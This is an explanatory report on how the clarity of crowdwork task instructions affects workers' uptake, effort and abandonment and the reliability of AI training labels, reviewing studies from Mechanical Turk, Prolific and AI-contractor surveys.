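# How Task Instructions Shape Crowdworkers' Effort and the Reliability of AI Training Labels

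## Crowdwork, labels and task clarity

Crowdwork is paid work that an organisation splits into small tasks and offers online to a large pool of strangers. Much of it is labelling, such as marking a comment as abusive or harmless, or drawing a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. AI developers need these labels because many models learn by correction. Software compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the model slightly toward the labelled answer, repeating this for a very large number of examples. Developers also hold back some labelled items to test the finished model. Both training and testing treat the labels as correct, and neither procedure distinguishes wrong labels from right ones.

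Annotators are people who label data, and crowdworkers are annotators who take on small tasks through an online platform. A requester is the person or organisation that posts a task and pays for it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, count three kinds of work as annotation: labelling in the narrow sense, evaluation (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two chatbot answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). Annotators depend heavily on written instructions in all three. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, write that annotator training commonly consists of a PDF, without feedback or questions, after which annotators go straight to live work.

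### From draft to finished label

Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace for this work for two decades. It opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Much of the research on task instructions used Mechanical Turk, and newer platforms follow a similar sequence.

The requester first splits a project into small tasks. In Amazon's example, a project to categorise 10,000 images became 10,000 microtasks, which hundreds of workers could do at the same time. The requester then wrote a title, a description and instructions, and set the reward and the number of different workers who would label each item. The requester also set how long a worker could hold a task and how soon payment went through if nobody reviewed the work. On Prolific, which is still open, the requester uploads a dataset, attaches instructions and sets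 the number of annotators per item, and the software distributes the items to annotators, according to Prolific's *Task Builder* guide.

Once a task is posted, workers decide whether to accept it. On Mechanical Turk they saw a list of titles, descriptions, rewards and time limits, and could often open a preview before accepting. Amazon warned requesters that workers might not do a posted task, since they skip tasks when the reward looks too small for the effort or the work does not appeal to them. Turkopticon's *Basics of how to be a good requester*, written from the workers' side, advises requesters to include their names, institution and contact details in the preview. A task's uptake is the share of workers who accept it after viewing it.

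After accepting a task, a worker labels the items and submits them, and the requester approves or rejects the submission. A rejected worker loses the payment and gets a worse approval record, which affects access to later tasks. In *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon told requesters to reject only work that clearly involved no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise people for errors caused by unclear instructions or an honest misreading. Similarly, Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows a requester to reject someone who typed gibberish where the study asked for a paragraph, but not someone whose accuracy fell below a threshold the requester chose. If a participant fails a fair comprehension check twice, Prolific lets the requester ask for the submission back, which frees the place without a rejection.

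Under these rules, requesters are supposed to distinguish workers who did not try from workers who did not understand, but a wrong label looks the same in either case. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, argue that requesters often overlook flaws in their own task design, attribute the poor results to bad faith, and refuse to pay.

Requesters plant gold items, whose correct labels they already know, to get evidence beyond the label itself. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a typical arrangement for screening photographs. Each task has 20 photos, five of them gold. The software approves a worker who gets at least four of the five right. Three workers do each task, and the software compares their answers on the other 15 photos, leaving out anyone who failed the gold items.

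The last step is to combine several workers' answers into one label. The simplest method is majority vote, which keeps the label that more than half of the workers chose. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) used this method with thirty Prolific workers, who each labelled the opinions in 200 sentences. It kept an annotation only if a majority agreed on the topic, on whether the opinion was favourable, and on the exact phrase it referred to. Researchers sometimes call the result a silver label to show that it rests on the annotators' consensus rather than a known answer.

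### Who does the work in 2026

Mechanical Turk paid a few cents for a typical task, and many of its workers had left for competitors by the time it closed, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). General platforms remain, including Prolific, which requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. But language models now do some of the simple labelling that once needed crowds. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the human role as moving toward small amounts of expert input on difficult cases. In that study, a little expert input helped language models revise a codebook (the written definitions and rules for a labelling job) until it outperformed one that experts had developed by hand. Instructions are therefore no less important, but some are now written for language models.

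The growth has been in companies that recruit professionals and place them with AI developers. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an average of over $130 each. Its recruits include doctors, lawyers and social workers, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) found that rates for specialists reach $150 an hour or more at Mercor and rivals such as Surge, Outlier and DataAnnotation. Many people in the same supply chain earn far less. The 160 US data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* earned a median of $15 an hour.

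These workers mostly talk with chatbots or evaluate those conversations. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and nearly all wrote prompts for language models or evaluated responses to other people's prompts. One journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* spent six months at xAI correcting transcripts, flagging unnatural phrasing and tracing how the company's chatbot, Grok, had arrived at made-up facts. Another checked AI-generated videos for Meta against quality standards. "Natural phrasing" and "quality" are much harder to define in writing than "contains a car", so the newer work probably depends more on its instructions than the old microtasks did. But most of the experiments on instructions used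 microtasks and ordinary crowdworkers, and it is unclear how far their results apply to a physician grading medical answers.

### Goal clarity and role clarity

Task clarity is how well workers can understand a task from its description. Gadiraju and colleagues took their definition from organisational psychology, where an earlier study had applied it to group leaders, and divided it into two parts. Goal clarity is how clear the desired result is, and role clarity is how clear the steps toward it are. A task can have one without the other. "Find the email address of this company's head of sales" leaves little doubt about the result, but a worker may not know whether to search the company's website, use a paid directory or guess from the pattern of other addresses. Conversely, a worker can follow "copy the third line of each receipt into the box" without knowing what the requester wants the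 line for or what to do when it is blank.

Clarity is also separate from difficulty. Gadiraju and colleagues compared workers' clarity ratings of real tasks with a computed complexity score for each task and found no overall correlation. They connect this to Sweller and Chandler's theory of learning, in which some of a task's mental load comes from the material itself and some from how it is presented. Better instructions can reduce only the second kind, so a faint shadow on an X-ray stays hard to judge however well the requester writes them.

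### The parts of an instruction

Harvey and colleagues treat annotation as measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument to capture it, applies the instrument to each item and checks the results. In crowdwork, the written instruction makes up most of the instrument. A complete instruction has seven parts, though few real ones have them all. Gadiraju and colleagues cite earlier researchers who complained that instructions are often ambiguous, omit boundary cases and lack adequate examples.

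Take an invented task. A bus company wants crowdworkers to sort passengers' messages into "Urgent" and "Not urgent".

| Part | Vague version | Clear version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Mark the urgent messages." | "Decide whether the night staff must act on each message within the hour." |
| Label definitions | None | "Urgent: the message reports a danger or a stranded passenger, and the problem is still going on. Not urgent: everything else." |
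| Steps | "Read carefully." | "Read the whole message. Ignore its tone. Choose one label." |
| Edge cases | None | "If you cannot tell whether the problem is over, choose Urgent." |
| Examples | None | "'The rear door keeps opening while we're moving': Urgent. 'LATE AGAIN, third day running!!!': Not urgent." |
| Acceptance criteria | "We reject poor work." | "We pay for every complete submission. Ten of the 100 messages have known answers. If you miss more than three, we will not offer you another batch." |
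| Purpose | None | "Your labels will train software that puts messages in order for the night staff." |

A worker who has the vague version of the instructions and reads the message in capitals has to guess whether "urgent" means that the passenger is upset, that the company ought to reply soon, or that somebody is in danger. Each reading is sensible, and "read carefully" does not help the worker choose among them. The threat to reject poor work increases the penalty for a wrong guess without making a right one more likely.

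The edge-case rule in the clear version settles a trade-off that the requester should decide. The bus company would rather have staff check a few false alarms than miss someone stuck at a depot at midnight. A worker told only the task's purpose might infer this preference, so knowing the purpose might affect accuracy as well as motivation. Experiments should test whether workers use the purpose this way, and whether the clear version is too long, since hurried workers can skip added lines.

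### Accuracy, agreement and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct. To compute it, the requester needs correct answers, and usually has them only for the gold items. Even those answers are generally experts' judgments and can be wrong or open to dispute. Agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. Annotation teams rely on it heavily because they can compute it without correct answers, as long as two or more people label the same items.

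Raw agreement flatters annotators, because two people choosing labels blindly will coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, subtracts that share:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two workers label the same 100 bus messages and each marks 30 as urgent. They agree that 20 messages are urgent and 60 are not, so $p_o$ = 0.80. If each had labeled at random at the same rates, the probability that both chose "Urgent" would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that both chose "Not urgent" would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so $p_e$ = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

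Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one label is rare. If two workers each mark four of 100 messages as urgent but have only one of those messages in common, they still agree on 94 of the 100, yet kappa is about 0.22.

Neither figure measures whether the workers are right. Suppose both workers read "urgent" as "angry". Of the 100 messages, 30 are angry, ten report a live emergency, and four are both. The workers mark the same 30 messages as urgent, so they agree on everything and reach a kappa of 1. But they have raised 26 false alarms and missed six of the ten emergencies, for an accuracy of 68%. A third worker who read "urgent" the same way would give the same labels, so a majority vote would not correct the errors. Harvey and colleagues make the general point that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement repeats, but not of validity,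 meaning that it captures the intended concept.

Low agreement does not prove that the instructions were bad. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had 12 academics record how research papers on language technology describe their annotation. The team gave them definitions, examples and coding rules, refined through pilot rounds and long discussions, but agreement between the annotators was still only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure related to kappa. The team then used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers, and found that authors often do not report agreement values or how they trained annotators. As a result, outsiders cannot check even the reliability of many published datasets.

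### Three routes from instructions to labels

Instructions can change the labels by affecting who starts the task, what those people understand, and how hard they try.

Workers decide whether to take a task when they preview it. A vague description may put off workers who fear a rejection and leave those who need the money more or worry less about their record. This affects the data if those who stay would label differently from those who leave. Eckman and colleagues compare this to opinion surveys, where results are biased if people's willingness to respond is correlated with their answers.

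In the bus example, diligent workers produced bad labels because they misunderstood "urgent". Unclear instructions can also reduce effort, the time and attention a worker puts in, which is distinct from both understanding and skill. A worker on piece rates who stops to puzzle over a confusing paragraph earns less per hour, and one who cannot tell what a good answer looks like has little reason to search for it.

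A requester who looks only at the finished labels will have trouble telling whether a worker skipped the definition or misunderstood it, and the two problems need different remedies. Rewriting the definition won't help if the worker never reads it. A bonus for careful work won't correct a misunderstanding, so a worker who thinks the label covers angry messages will keep applying it to them.

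## How common unclear tasks are and whether workers start them

Gadiraju and colleagues found that workers looking back on their jobs remember many unclear tasks, but workers rating a sample of live tasks find most of them reasonably clear. Both results come from the same paper, so the discrepancy is not just a disagreement between research groups.

### What workers remember

In that paper's survey, 100 experienced workers on CrowdFlower, a microtask platform, estimated what share of their past tasks had been unclear. About 49% said 30% or less, 37% said between 31% and 60%, and 14% said more than 60%. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of roughly 35%. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had done more than 500 tasks, so beginners' confusion can't explain much of this.

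In answers to a free-text question, workers complained that instructions were blank, vague, inconsistent or too wordy, that the English was too advanced or broken, and that requesters seldom gave examples. Some of the trouble was clearly due to language. A fifth of the workers used a translator on more than half of the tasks they completed, and 18% used a dictionary or similar aid that often. Requesters fluent in English could easily miss this problem.

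About 27% of workers completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across, while another 27% completed fewer than a tenth. An unclear task therefore gets few answers from the second group and more from the first, who submit them without being sure what the requester wanted.

Professional annotators have similar complaints. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed full-time staff at five annotation companies and kept 298 of 363 responses after removing careless ones. Respondents cited poor instructions as a cause of problems in their daily work more often than anything else, including trouble concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most wanted requesters to put more time and money into writing instructions, though longer text alone did not help in the team's next experiment. Annotators have a reason to blame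 the instructions before themselves, but half did admit to trouble concentrating. The company understand.ai also supplied the study's annotations, paid for part of the work and had employed Rädsch. Annotation suppliers benefit if people blame bad labels on the client's instructions.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran the most recent survey, reported in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, September 2025). They asked 160 US data workers whether their employer had clearly stated the metrics for staying in good standing. Half said the metrics were somewhat unclear, 36% said very unclear, and 14% said completely clear. Most (83%) also said that at least once a month they got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A fact checker in Florida described instructions going through three or four revisions back to back, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable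 work.

That 75% is one person's guess, and the survey percentages also call for caution. The union organises these workers and used the report to argue for their right to bargain. It recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The question about metrics concerns how employers judge workers, which is closer to acceptance criteria than to label definitions. The survey is better evidence that complaints about clarity did not end with the old microtasks than that 86% of data workers face unclear instructions.

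In *Mining Crowdsourcing Problems from Discussion Forums of Workers*, by contrast, Nouri, Wachsmuth and Engels (2020) found no separate group of complaints about ambiguous instructions. They collected 8,610 negative reviews of Mechanical Turk requesters from the worker forum Turkopticon. They sorted the reviews using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and named each group by hand. Tasks that took more time or effort than the requester had allowed for made up 44% of the complaints. Unfair rejection accounted for 17.1% and low pay for 12.1%, and most of the rest concerned broken task pages.

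The method picks up only each review's main theme, so it can miss problems with instructions when workers complain about the consequences and don't mention the instructions themselves. For example, one review that the team filed under unfair rejection came from a man whose survey the requester had rejected because of his sex, although he had seen nothing in the task that excluded men. The underlying problem was a missing eligibility rule, but he complained about the rejection. Still, Nouri (2024), in *Automated Writing Assistance for Task Description Clarity in Crowdsourcing*, goes too far in presenting unclear instructions as the primary problem that the forum analysis and an accompanying literature review found. The forum evidence suggests that workers mind losing time and money most, and that unclear instructions are one of several causes of both.

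### How workers rate live tasks

Gadiraju and colleagues sampled 7,100 tasks posted on Mechanical Turk between October 2013 and September 2014 and had five workers rate the clarity of each from 1 to 5. Overall clarity averaged 3.77, which the researchers call moderately clear. Goal clarity (how clear it was what the requester wanted) and role clarity (how clear it was how to produce it) both averaged 3.76.

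Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, set out to document how bad instructions on Mechanical Turk were, and were surprised by how well workers rated them. They took one live task from each of 135 randomly chosen requesters and showed screenshots of each task to three workers. On a five-point scale, the tasks averaged 4.25 for vocabulary, 4.07 for logical order and 3.99 for how well they specified the data the requester wanted. Of the 135 tasks, 125 (92.6%) scored 3 or more. An expert rater also checked the tasks against common advice for requesters. Most tasks followed most of the advice, and 81% clearly defined what each input meant. The exception was acceptance criteria, which determine whether workers get paid and which 77% of the tasks did not explain.

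These averages are less reassuring than they look, partly because the share of tasks counted as unclear depends on where one draws the line. If the 7,100 task scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Gadiraju and colleagues report, about 7% of tasks fall below 3, but about 30% fall below 3.5. In *What Is Unclear?*, Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) asked workers how far they agreed that each task description in the same collection was unclear. Workers agreed that 25% of the descriptions were unclear. The team's main table gives 34% because it also includes descriptions rated at the midpoint, which Wu and Quinn count as clear.

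The re-rating also showed that most of the 7,007 records in the published collection were near-copies of one another, and only 2,663 were distinct. Removing the near-copies reduced the number of tasks that asked workers to verify something from 1,200 to 71. Requesters who posted the same template hundreds of times therefore had a large influence on the original average of 3.77.

Nouri and colleagues had workers rate half of the distinct descriptions. These averaged only 23 words and punctuation marks, including the title, so they were closer to advertisements than to full instructions. One read, in full, "Do a google search" followed by "Do a google search to make sure site is indexed". Unsurprisingly, on the looser count, half of the descriptions failed to specify the steps and 52% failed to specify the acceptance criteria. The ratings were also noisy. The statistical model that combined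 them gave each rater a reliability score, in effect from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.13.

### Why memories and ratings differ

Wu and Quinn offer several explanations for their unexpectedly good scores. The simplest is that their raters looked at screenshots without doing the work themselves. An instruction can seem complete until the worker meets an item it doesn't cover. For example, "Mark the urgent messages" seems clear until a worker has to decide whether an angry message about a late bus is urgent.

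Two details in the study support this. The same raters who gave the text an average of 4.10 gave only 3.60 for their confidence in answering correctly, so they found the wording easier to follow than the task itself. Before taking the screenshots, Wu and Quinn also dropped tasks that were blank, that hid their instructions until a worker accepted, or that needed an external website. Raters could not have judged hidden instructions, but these exclusions probably removed some of the worst tasks on the platform. Wu and Quinn could compare viewing a task with doing it on only one measure, enjoyment, and only for a task of their own. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0556), so the question remains open.

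Another of their explanations is survivorship. Requesters who write bad instructions get bad data, and then either improve or give up, so those still active are mostly competent. Of the 135 requesters in the sample, 128 had posted tasks before. Gadiraju and colleagues found that requesters who had posted more tasks wrote slightly clearer ones, but that posting more did not predict how much a requester's clarity changed. That looks more like weak requesters leaving than like requesters learning, although the correlation was weak. Survivorship explains well why novice requesters and academics hear so much about bad task design. It explains workers' complaints less well, because workers meet the same surviving requesters that the raters judged. Workers will also have met many requesters who later quit, but with only a few such newcomers active at a time, they seem unlikely to account for a third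 of anyone's tasks.

Wu and Quinn also suggest that confusing tasks are memorable. A worker who loses ten minutes and a payment because of unclear instructions would remember that task better than forty that went smoothly, and would then overestimate the share of unclear tasks in a survey. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it here. Testing it would require workers to log each task as they finished it, so that researchers could compare the log with a later estimate.

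The screenshot explanation seems the strongest of the three because, if it is correct, both groups of workers could be right about what they saw. In that case, somewhat less than a tenth of live tasks were confusing at first sight. About another fifth were moderately clear, and these are the most likely to turn out unclear once a worker begins. These ratings all cover Mechanical Turk tasks from 2017 or earlier. Comparable ratings of the work that contractors now do for AI developers would be valuable, but confidentiality agreements make those tasks much harder to sample.

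### Starting a task as a bet on hourly pay

A worker who previews a task knows the reward, but has to guess how long the work will take and whether the requester will approve it. What matters to someone who does this for a living is roughly:

$$\text{expected hourly pay} = \frac{\text{reward} \times \text{chance of approval}}{\text{minutes needed}} \times 60$$

Suppose a task pays $0.50 and takes three minutes, which works out to $10 an hour if approval is certain. If confusing instructions add two minutes of work and a 20% risk of rejection, the expected payment falls to $0.40 and the hourly rate to $4.80. The extra time alone would cut the rate to $6, and the rejection risk alone would cut it to $8. The task has lost about half its appeal to workers, but the requester sees only the unchanged $0.50 price.

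If the requester offers 20 identical tasks, the worker has to puzzle over the instructions only once. Those two minutes are spread over the whole batch, so the expected rate is about $7.74 if the rejection risk stays the same. But the risk may get worse, because someone who misreads the instructions will probably make the same mistake in all 20 tasks and could lose the pay for the whole batch, along with a good approval record.

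According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a requester called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk during a slow season. Some workers completed hundreds before realising that it was rejecting everything without explanation. The platform's rules allowed it to keep the rejected work without paying. After an experience like that, a worker will reasonably treat an unknown requester with vague acceptance criteria as a bad risk, even if that requester is honest.

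Workers who read slowly also risk running out of time and going unpaid on tasks with time limits. Workers in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) spent a median of 4.5 minutes a day on tasks that timed out before they could be paid. Losses can be larger in today's AI work. A former Outlier contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about assignments that gave contractors two hours to keep probing a chatbot until it broke a rule. Those who ran out of time were paid nothing for the two hours. In the same survey, more than 60% of the workers with target times said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short.

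Few workers can do this calculation precisely, because even the time is hard to measure. *TurkScanner* (2019), which presents a system that predicts the hourly wage of microtasks, recorded working time in three ways. One, the interval between accepting and finishing a task, includes any breaks. Another, a timer that runs only while the task's browser tab is in view, misses work done in other tabs, such as a web search. Since even automatic timers have these problems, a worker glancing at a preview is making a very rough estimate, and may well use the quality of the writing as a clue to everything else.

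Workers' accounts of how they choose tasks broadly fit the idea of a bet. In *Exploring Task Properties in Crowdsourcing*, Schulze, Seedorf and colleagues (2011) had 345 Mechanical Turk workers rank the properties that matter to them, and found that age, gender and education made little difference. According to *Exploring common tasks in crowdwork*, the fourteen properties they identified include high reward, simplicity and the availability of many tasks of the same kind. A simple task takes less time, and a long run of similar tasks spreads the time spent reading the instructions over more work. Workers also choose tasks for interest as well as pay, and a stated purpose may affect who takes part.

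### Wu and Quinn's eight versions

Preferences in a survey may not match what people do when money is at stake. Wu and Quinn tested this by posting eight versions of one task on Mechanical Turk. The task asked workers to extract information from a picture and follow certain constraints, such as entering web addresses in shortened form. A control version deliberately broke seven common guidelines for writing instructions, and each of the other versions followed only one of them. Fifteen workers completed each version, 120 in all, for $0.75 each.

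The researchers found significant differences between the versions in uptake and accuracy, but not in time spent or enjoyment. The table gives each version's difference from the control in uptake and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Guideline followed | What it asks of the requester | Uptake: points below the control | Accuracy: points from the control, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Put steps or rules in a bulleted list | 19.5 | 3.3 |
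| Meaning | Define what each input means | 26.2 | 10.0 |
| Format | Specify the format of the answer | 20.9 | 10.0 |
| Tools | Name the tools or methods to use | 18.2 | 30.0 |
| Examples | Illustrate what a good answer looks like | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| Explanations | State the criteria for acceptance and rejection | 45.4 | 3.3 |
| Independence | Make each question answerable on its own | 19.9 | 20.0 |
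| *Gap needed for significance* | | *28.3* | *32.0* |

The version with the worst instructions had the highest uptake. Only the version that stated the acceptance criteria had significantly lower uptake, and the drop was very large. Wu and Quinn attribute this to its length, which was 199 words, compared with 89 for the control and an average of about 90 for all versions except this one. They conclude that workers skip wordy tasks, and advise requesters who want quick results to keep instructions short.

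Length may be the reason, but the wording is an equally good candidate. The longest version was also the only one that set out which errors would lead to rejection, and a worker deciding whether to start might have read it as a warning that this requester rejects people. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It would have helped to post another version with a hundred words of harmless padding, one with the criteria in two sentences, or one like the invented bus company's, which promises to pay for every complete submission.

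No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy, but three pairs differed significantly when Wu and Quinn compared every version with every other. Workers were more accurate with the version that named the tools than with the acceptance criteria or the independent questions, and more accurate with examples than with the independent questions. Many workers had failed to shorten the web addresses, a step that the versions with tools and examples both covered. This suggests that an instruction helps when it addresses a mistake workers are making.

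The statistics behind this are fragile. In the paper's figures, the version with tools was 30 points from the control and the version with acceptance criteria was 3.3 points from it, so the two can be at most 33.3 points apart, not the 40 that Wu and Quinn report. That is less than the 37.2 points the pairwise test required for significance. Only two significant pairs remain, and both involve the version with independent questions, which the figures imply did worse than the control. Part of the apparent benefit of tools and examples therefore comes from comparing them with an unusually poor result.

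Groups of 15 workers can reliably detect only very large effects. If each worker is either right or wrong, one person changes a version's accuracy by almost seven points. If examples raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, a gain any requester would welcome, an experiment with 15 workers per version would miss it about four times out of five, even before correcting for the many comparisons. Detecting it reliably would take about 90 workers per version. The lack of a significant gain over the control is therefore very weak evidence that good instructions don't work. Every version also broke at least six of the seven guidelines, so the experiment did not test a well-written instruction.

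### What goes with faster pickup

*Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analyzes records of 27 million completed tasks from an unnamed commercial marketplace, covering 2012 to 2016 and more than 70,000 workers. The study groups repeated postings of the same task so that large requesters do not dominate, splits the groups by one feature at a time, and compares the medians.

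The researchers measured speed by pickup time, the delay between a batch being posted and a worker starting a task in it. They had no correct answers to compare against, so instead of error they measured disagreement, the share of worker pairs who gave different answers to the same question.

| Feature of the task | Median pickup time, without and with the feature | Median disagreement, without and with the feature |
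|---|---|---|
| Prominent examples | 105 and 23 minutes | 0.128 and 0.101 |
| Images | 131 and 41 minutes | No clear link |
| More than 466 words on the page | No clear link | 0.147 and 0.108 |
| Many items in the batch | 75 and 136 minutes | 0.169 and 0.086 |
| Text boxes to fill in | No clear link | 0.102 and 0.160 |

Workers started tasks with examples more than four times as fast as tasks without them. Jain and colleagues suggest that an example makes a task look well defined. If workers are betting on their hourly pay when they accept a task, an example would also help them judge the time and risk quickly. Disagreement was lowest in large batches, perhaps because workers improve with practice or because long runs of work attract more serious workers. Items in large batches were picked up more slowly, probably because a limited number of workers go through them one after another and the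 later items have to wait.

All of these are correlations, and the records did not include pay. Requesters who write examples may also pay better and reject less work, in which case workers would start their tasks quickly even without the examples. Only 93 of the 2,938 task groups in the comparison had prominent examples, so the finding also rests on few cases. The CrowdFlower workers likewise said that requesters seldom give examples.

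Wordy pages did not put workers off in these records, but uptake of Wu and Quinn's longest version was 45 percentage points lower than the control's. Both findings can hold because uptake falls with every worker who looks and leaves, while pickup time depends only on how soon somebody starts. On a busy marketplace, a task with long instructions can lose most of the workers who open it and still be started within minutes. The word counts also differ, because Jain and colleagues counted every word on the page, including the material to be labelled. A page with more than 466 words might therefore contain a one-line instruction and a long article. They found that extra words were associated with much lower disagreement in tasks that required gathering information, but with no difference in simple rating tasks.

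The downside of a clear instruction for a requester probably depends on how scarce eligible workers are. A requester with thousands of them can lose half at the preview without harm, provided those who stay are not worse at the job, but a requester who needs forty nurses who speak Portuguese cannot.

### Workers who start and then leave

Workers who accept a task and discover partway through that it is slower or less clear than the preview suggested can still abandon it, but they usually get nothing for the time already spent. *All Those Wasted Hours* (Han, Roitero and colleagues, 2019) reports that this kind of abandonment is widespread, that it lowers workers' real hourly wages, and that it can affect what researchers conclude from the data. *The impact of task abandonment in crowdsourcing* (Han, Roitero and Gadiraju, 2021) describes people dropping out at every stage from the preview onwards.

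*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) reports on a demanding task in which workers judged whether public statements were true. Of the 681 workers who began, 29% finished, 52% quit and 18% failed the quality checks too often. About 27% quit immediately after the opening questionnaire, before judging any statements. In a later, longer task of the same type, reported in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), only 302 of 2,742 workers (11%) finished, while 75% quit and 14% failed at least one check.

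None of these studies varied the clarity of the instructions, so they don't show how much abandonment confusion causes. Length clearly plays a part, since the task with more questions lost more people. The reasons workers gave don't help much either. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), workers looked for bugs in computer code, and 106 of those who quit explained why. Of these, 69 chose "too difficult", 11 "too long", 7 "too boring" and 19 some other reason. "Too difficult" could mean that either the code or the question about it was hard to follow. Requesters could distinguish the two by offering "I did not understand what to do" as a separate answer.

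Abandonment also distorts the feedback that requesters receive. In the truthfulness study, the comment box came at the end of the task, which more than two thirds of the workers never reached. Most of the workers who left a comment said they had enjoyed the task and would like to do similar ones, and the researchers took this as a first indication that people had done the work properly.

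## Rules, length and examples in labelling instructions

Workers who accept a task and stay with it may still skip its instructions. In *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015) tested how many do by posting three fake geography quizzes. Workers passed by entering the same secret answer for all ten questions, and the researchers made that answer easier to find with each quiz.

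Two crowds took each quiz. Workers in the vetted crowd had each answered at least 100 test questions in earlier tasks and got at least 70% of them right. The unvetted crowd was open to anyone and was mostly beginners and people with poor records.

| Where the secret answer was | Unvetted workers who passed | Vetted workers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| In the second paragraph of ordinary-looking instructions | 129 of 509 (25%) | 80 of 297 (27%) |
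| In instructions that opened with a prominent warning to read on | 159 of 339 (47%) | 121 of 292 (41%) |
| In the title of the task | 187 of 328 (57%) | 114 of 143 (80%) |

Rothwell and colleagues conclude that most crowdworkers do not read instructions carefully, and that those with good records are no better unless the message is almost impossible to miss. The figures for unvetted workers probably exaggerate the problem, because 43% failed even when the title gave the answer, and some of these may have been automated programs, which would fail any version. The figures for vetted workers are more informative. About 80% of them acted on the title but only 27% acted on the second paragraph, so roughly half were paying some attention to the task and still missed the instructions.

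People can also do a geography quiz without instructions, so skipping them is a sensible way to save time. That makes the finding weaker evidence about tasks that workers can't begin without reading the instructions. The workers' response to failing is more worrying. The researchers told those who failed that the answers were in the instructions and suggested going back to them. About 1% disputed their result, and none of their messages showed any sign of rereading.

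In another experiment, Rothwell and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed the layout. Workers had to pick out the channels, genres, people and programmes mentioned in sentences about television. One layout made them retype each sentence with tags inserted by hand and scroll to the top of the page to check the rules. The other gave them a box for each category, with that category's rules and examples in a pop-up beside it. With the first layout, 45.5% of workers failed the entry quiz, compared with 11.1% with the second. Accuracy among those who passed was similar (89% and 92%). Only 26 workers did the tagging, and the difference in quiz results may partly reflect the difficulty of typing tags rather than of checking the rules. Still, it takes a requester little effort to put each rule next to the decision it governs.

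### Rules and standards

Workers who read the instructions may still have to work out the hard part of the decision themselves. Legal scholars distinguish between rules, which name the facts that decide a case, and standards, which state a general criterion and leave its application to someone else. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at excessive speed" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because the writer has to decide in advance which facts matter. With a standard, each person who applies it has to do that work. Rules should therefore be worth the extra effort when similar cases come up often, as they do in labelling.

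*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested this with 307 workers from Prolific. Each worker labelled the building entrances in the same 100 photographs as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers randomly gave each worker one of three sets of guidelines, which stayed on the screen next to every photograph.

| Guidelines | What they told the worker |
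|---|---|
| Standard | An entrance "must be accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person". |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, though a "small doorstep or curb" is acceptable if technically necessary. Ramps must be easy to use and safe. |
| Rules | No steps, though a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm is acceptable. Judge the height by eye, asking whether the picture shows a stair or a mere doorstep. Ramps must be easy to use and safe, and "must feature a handrail". |

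Even the full rules are partly a standard, because they leave the worker to judge what counts as "easy to use and safe". Within each group, the researchers also offered some workers, chosen at random, a £3 bonus for accuracy. A worker earned the bonus if at least eight of ten answers, picked at random from their 100, were correct.

Workers with rules labelled 85.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the standard. Accuracy was therefore 10.7 percentage points, or 14%, higher with rules than with the standard. The bonus made much less difference. Workers who could earn it labelled 80.1% correctly, and the others 78.2%. Laux and colleagues describe this as a 3% increase, though the difference is closer to 2%.

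The averages in the paper imply roughly these results for the six groups, assuming that the groups were about the same size:

| Guidelines | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 76% |
| Incomplete rules | 76% | 78% |
| Rules | 84.5% | 86.7% |

Laux and colleagues report the 86.7% figure in the body of their paper, but their abstract gives 87.5% for the same group.

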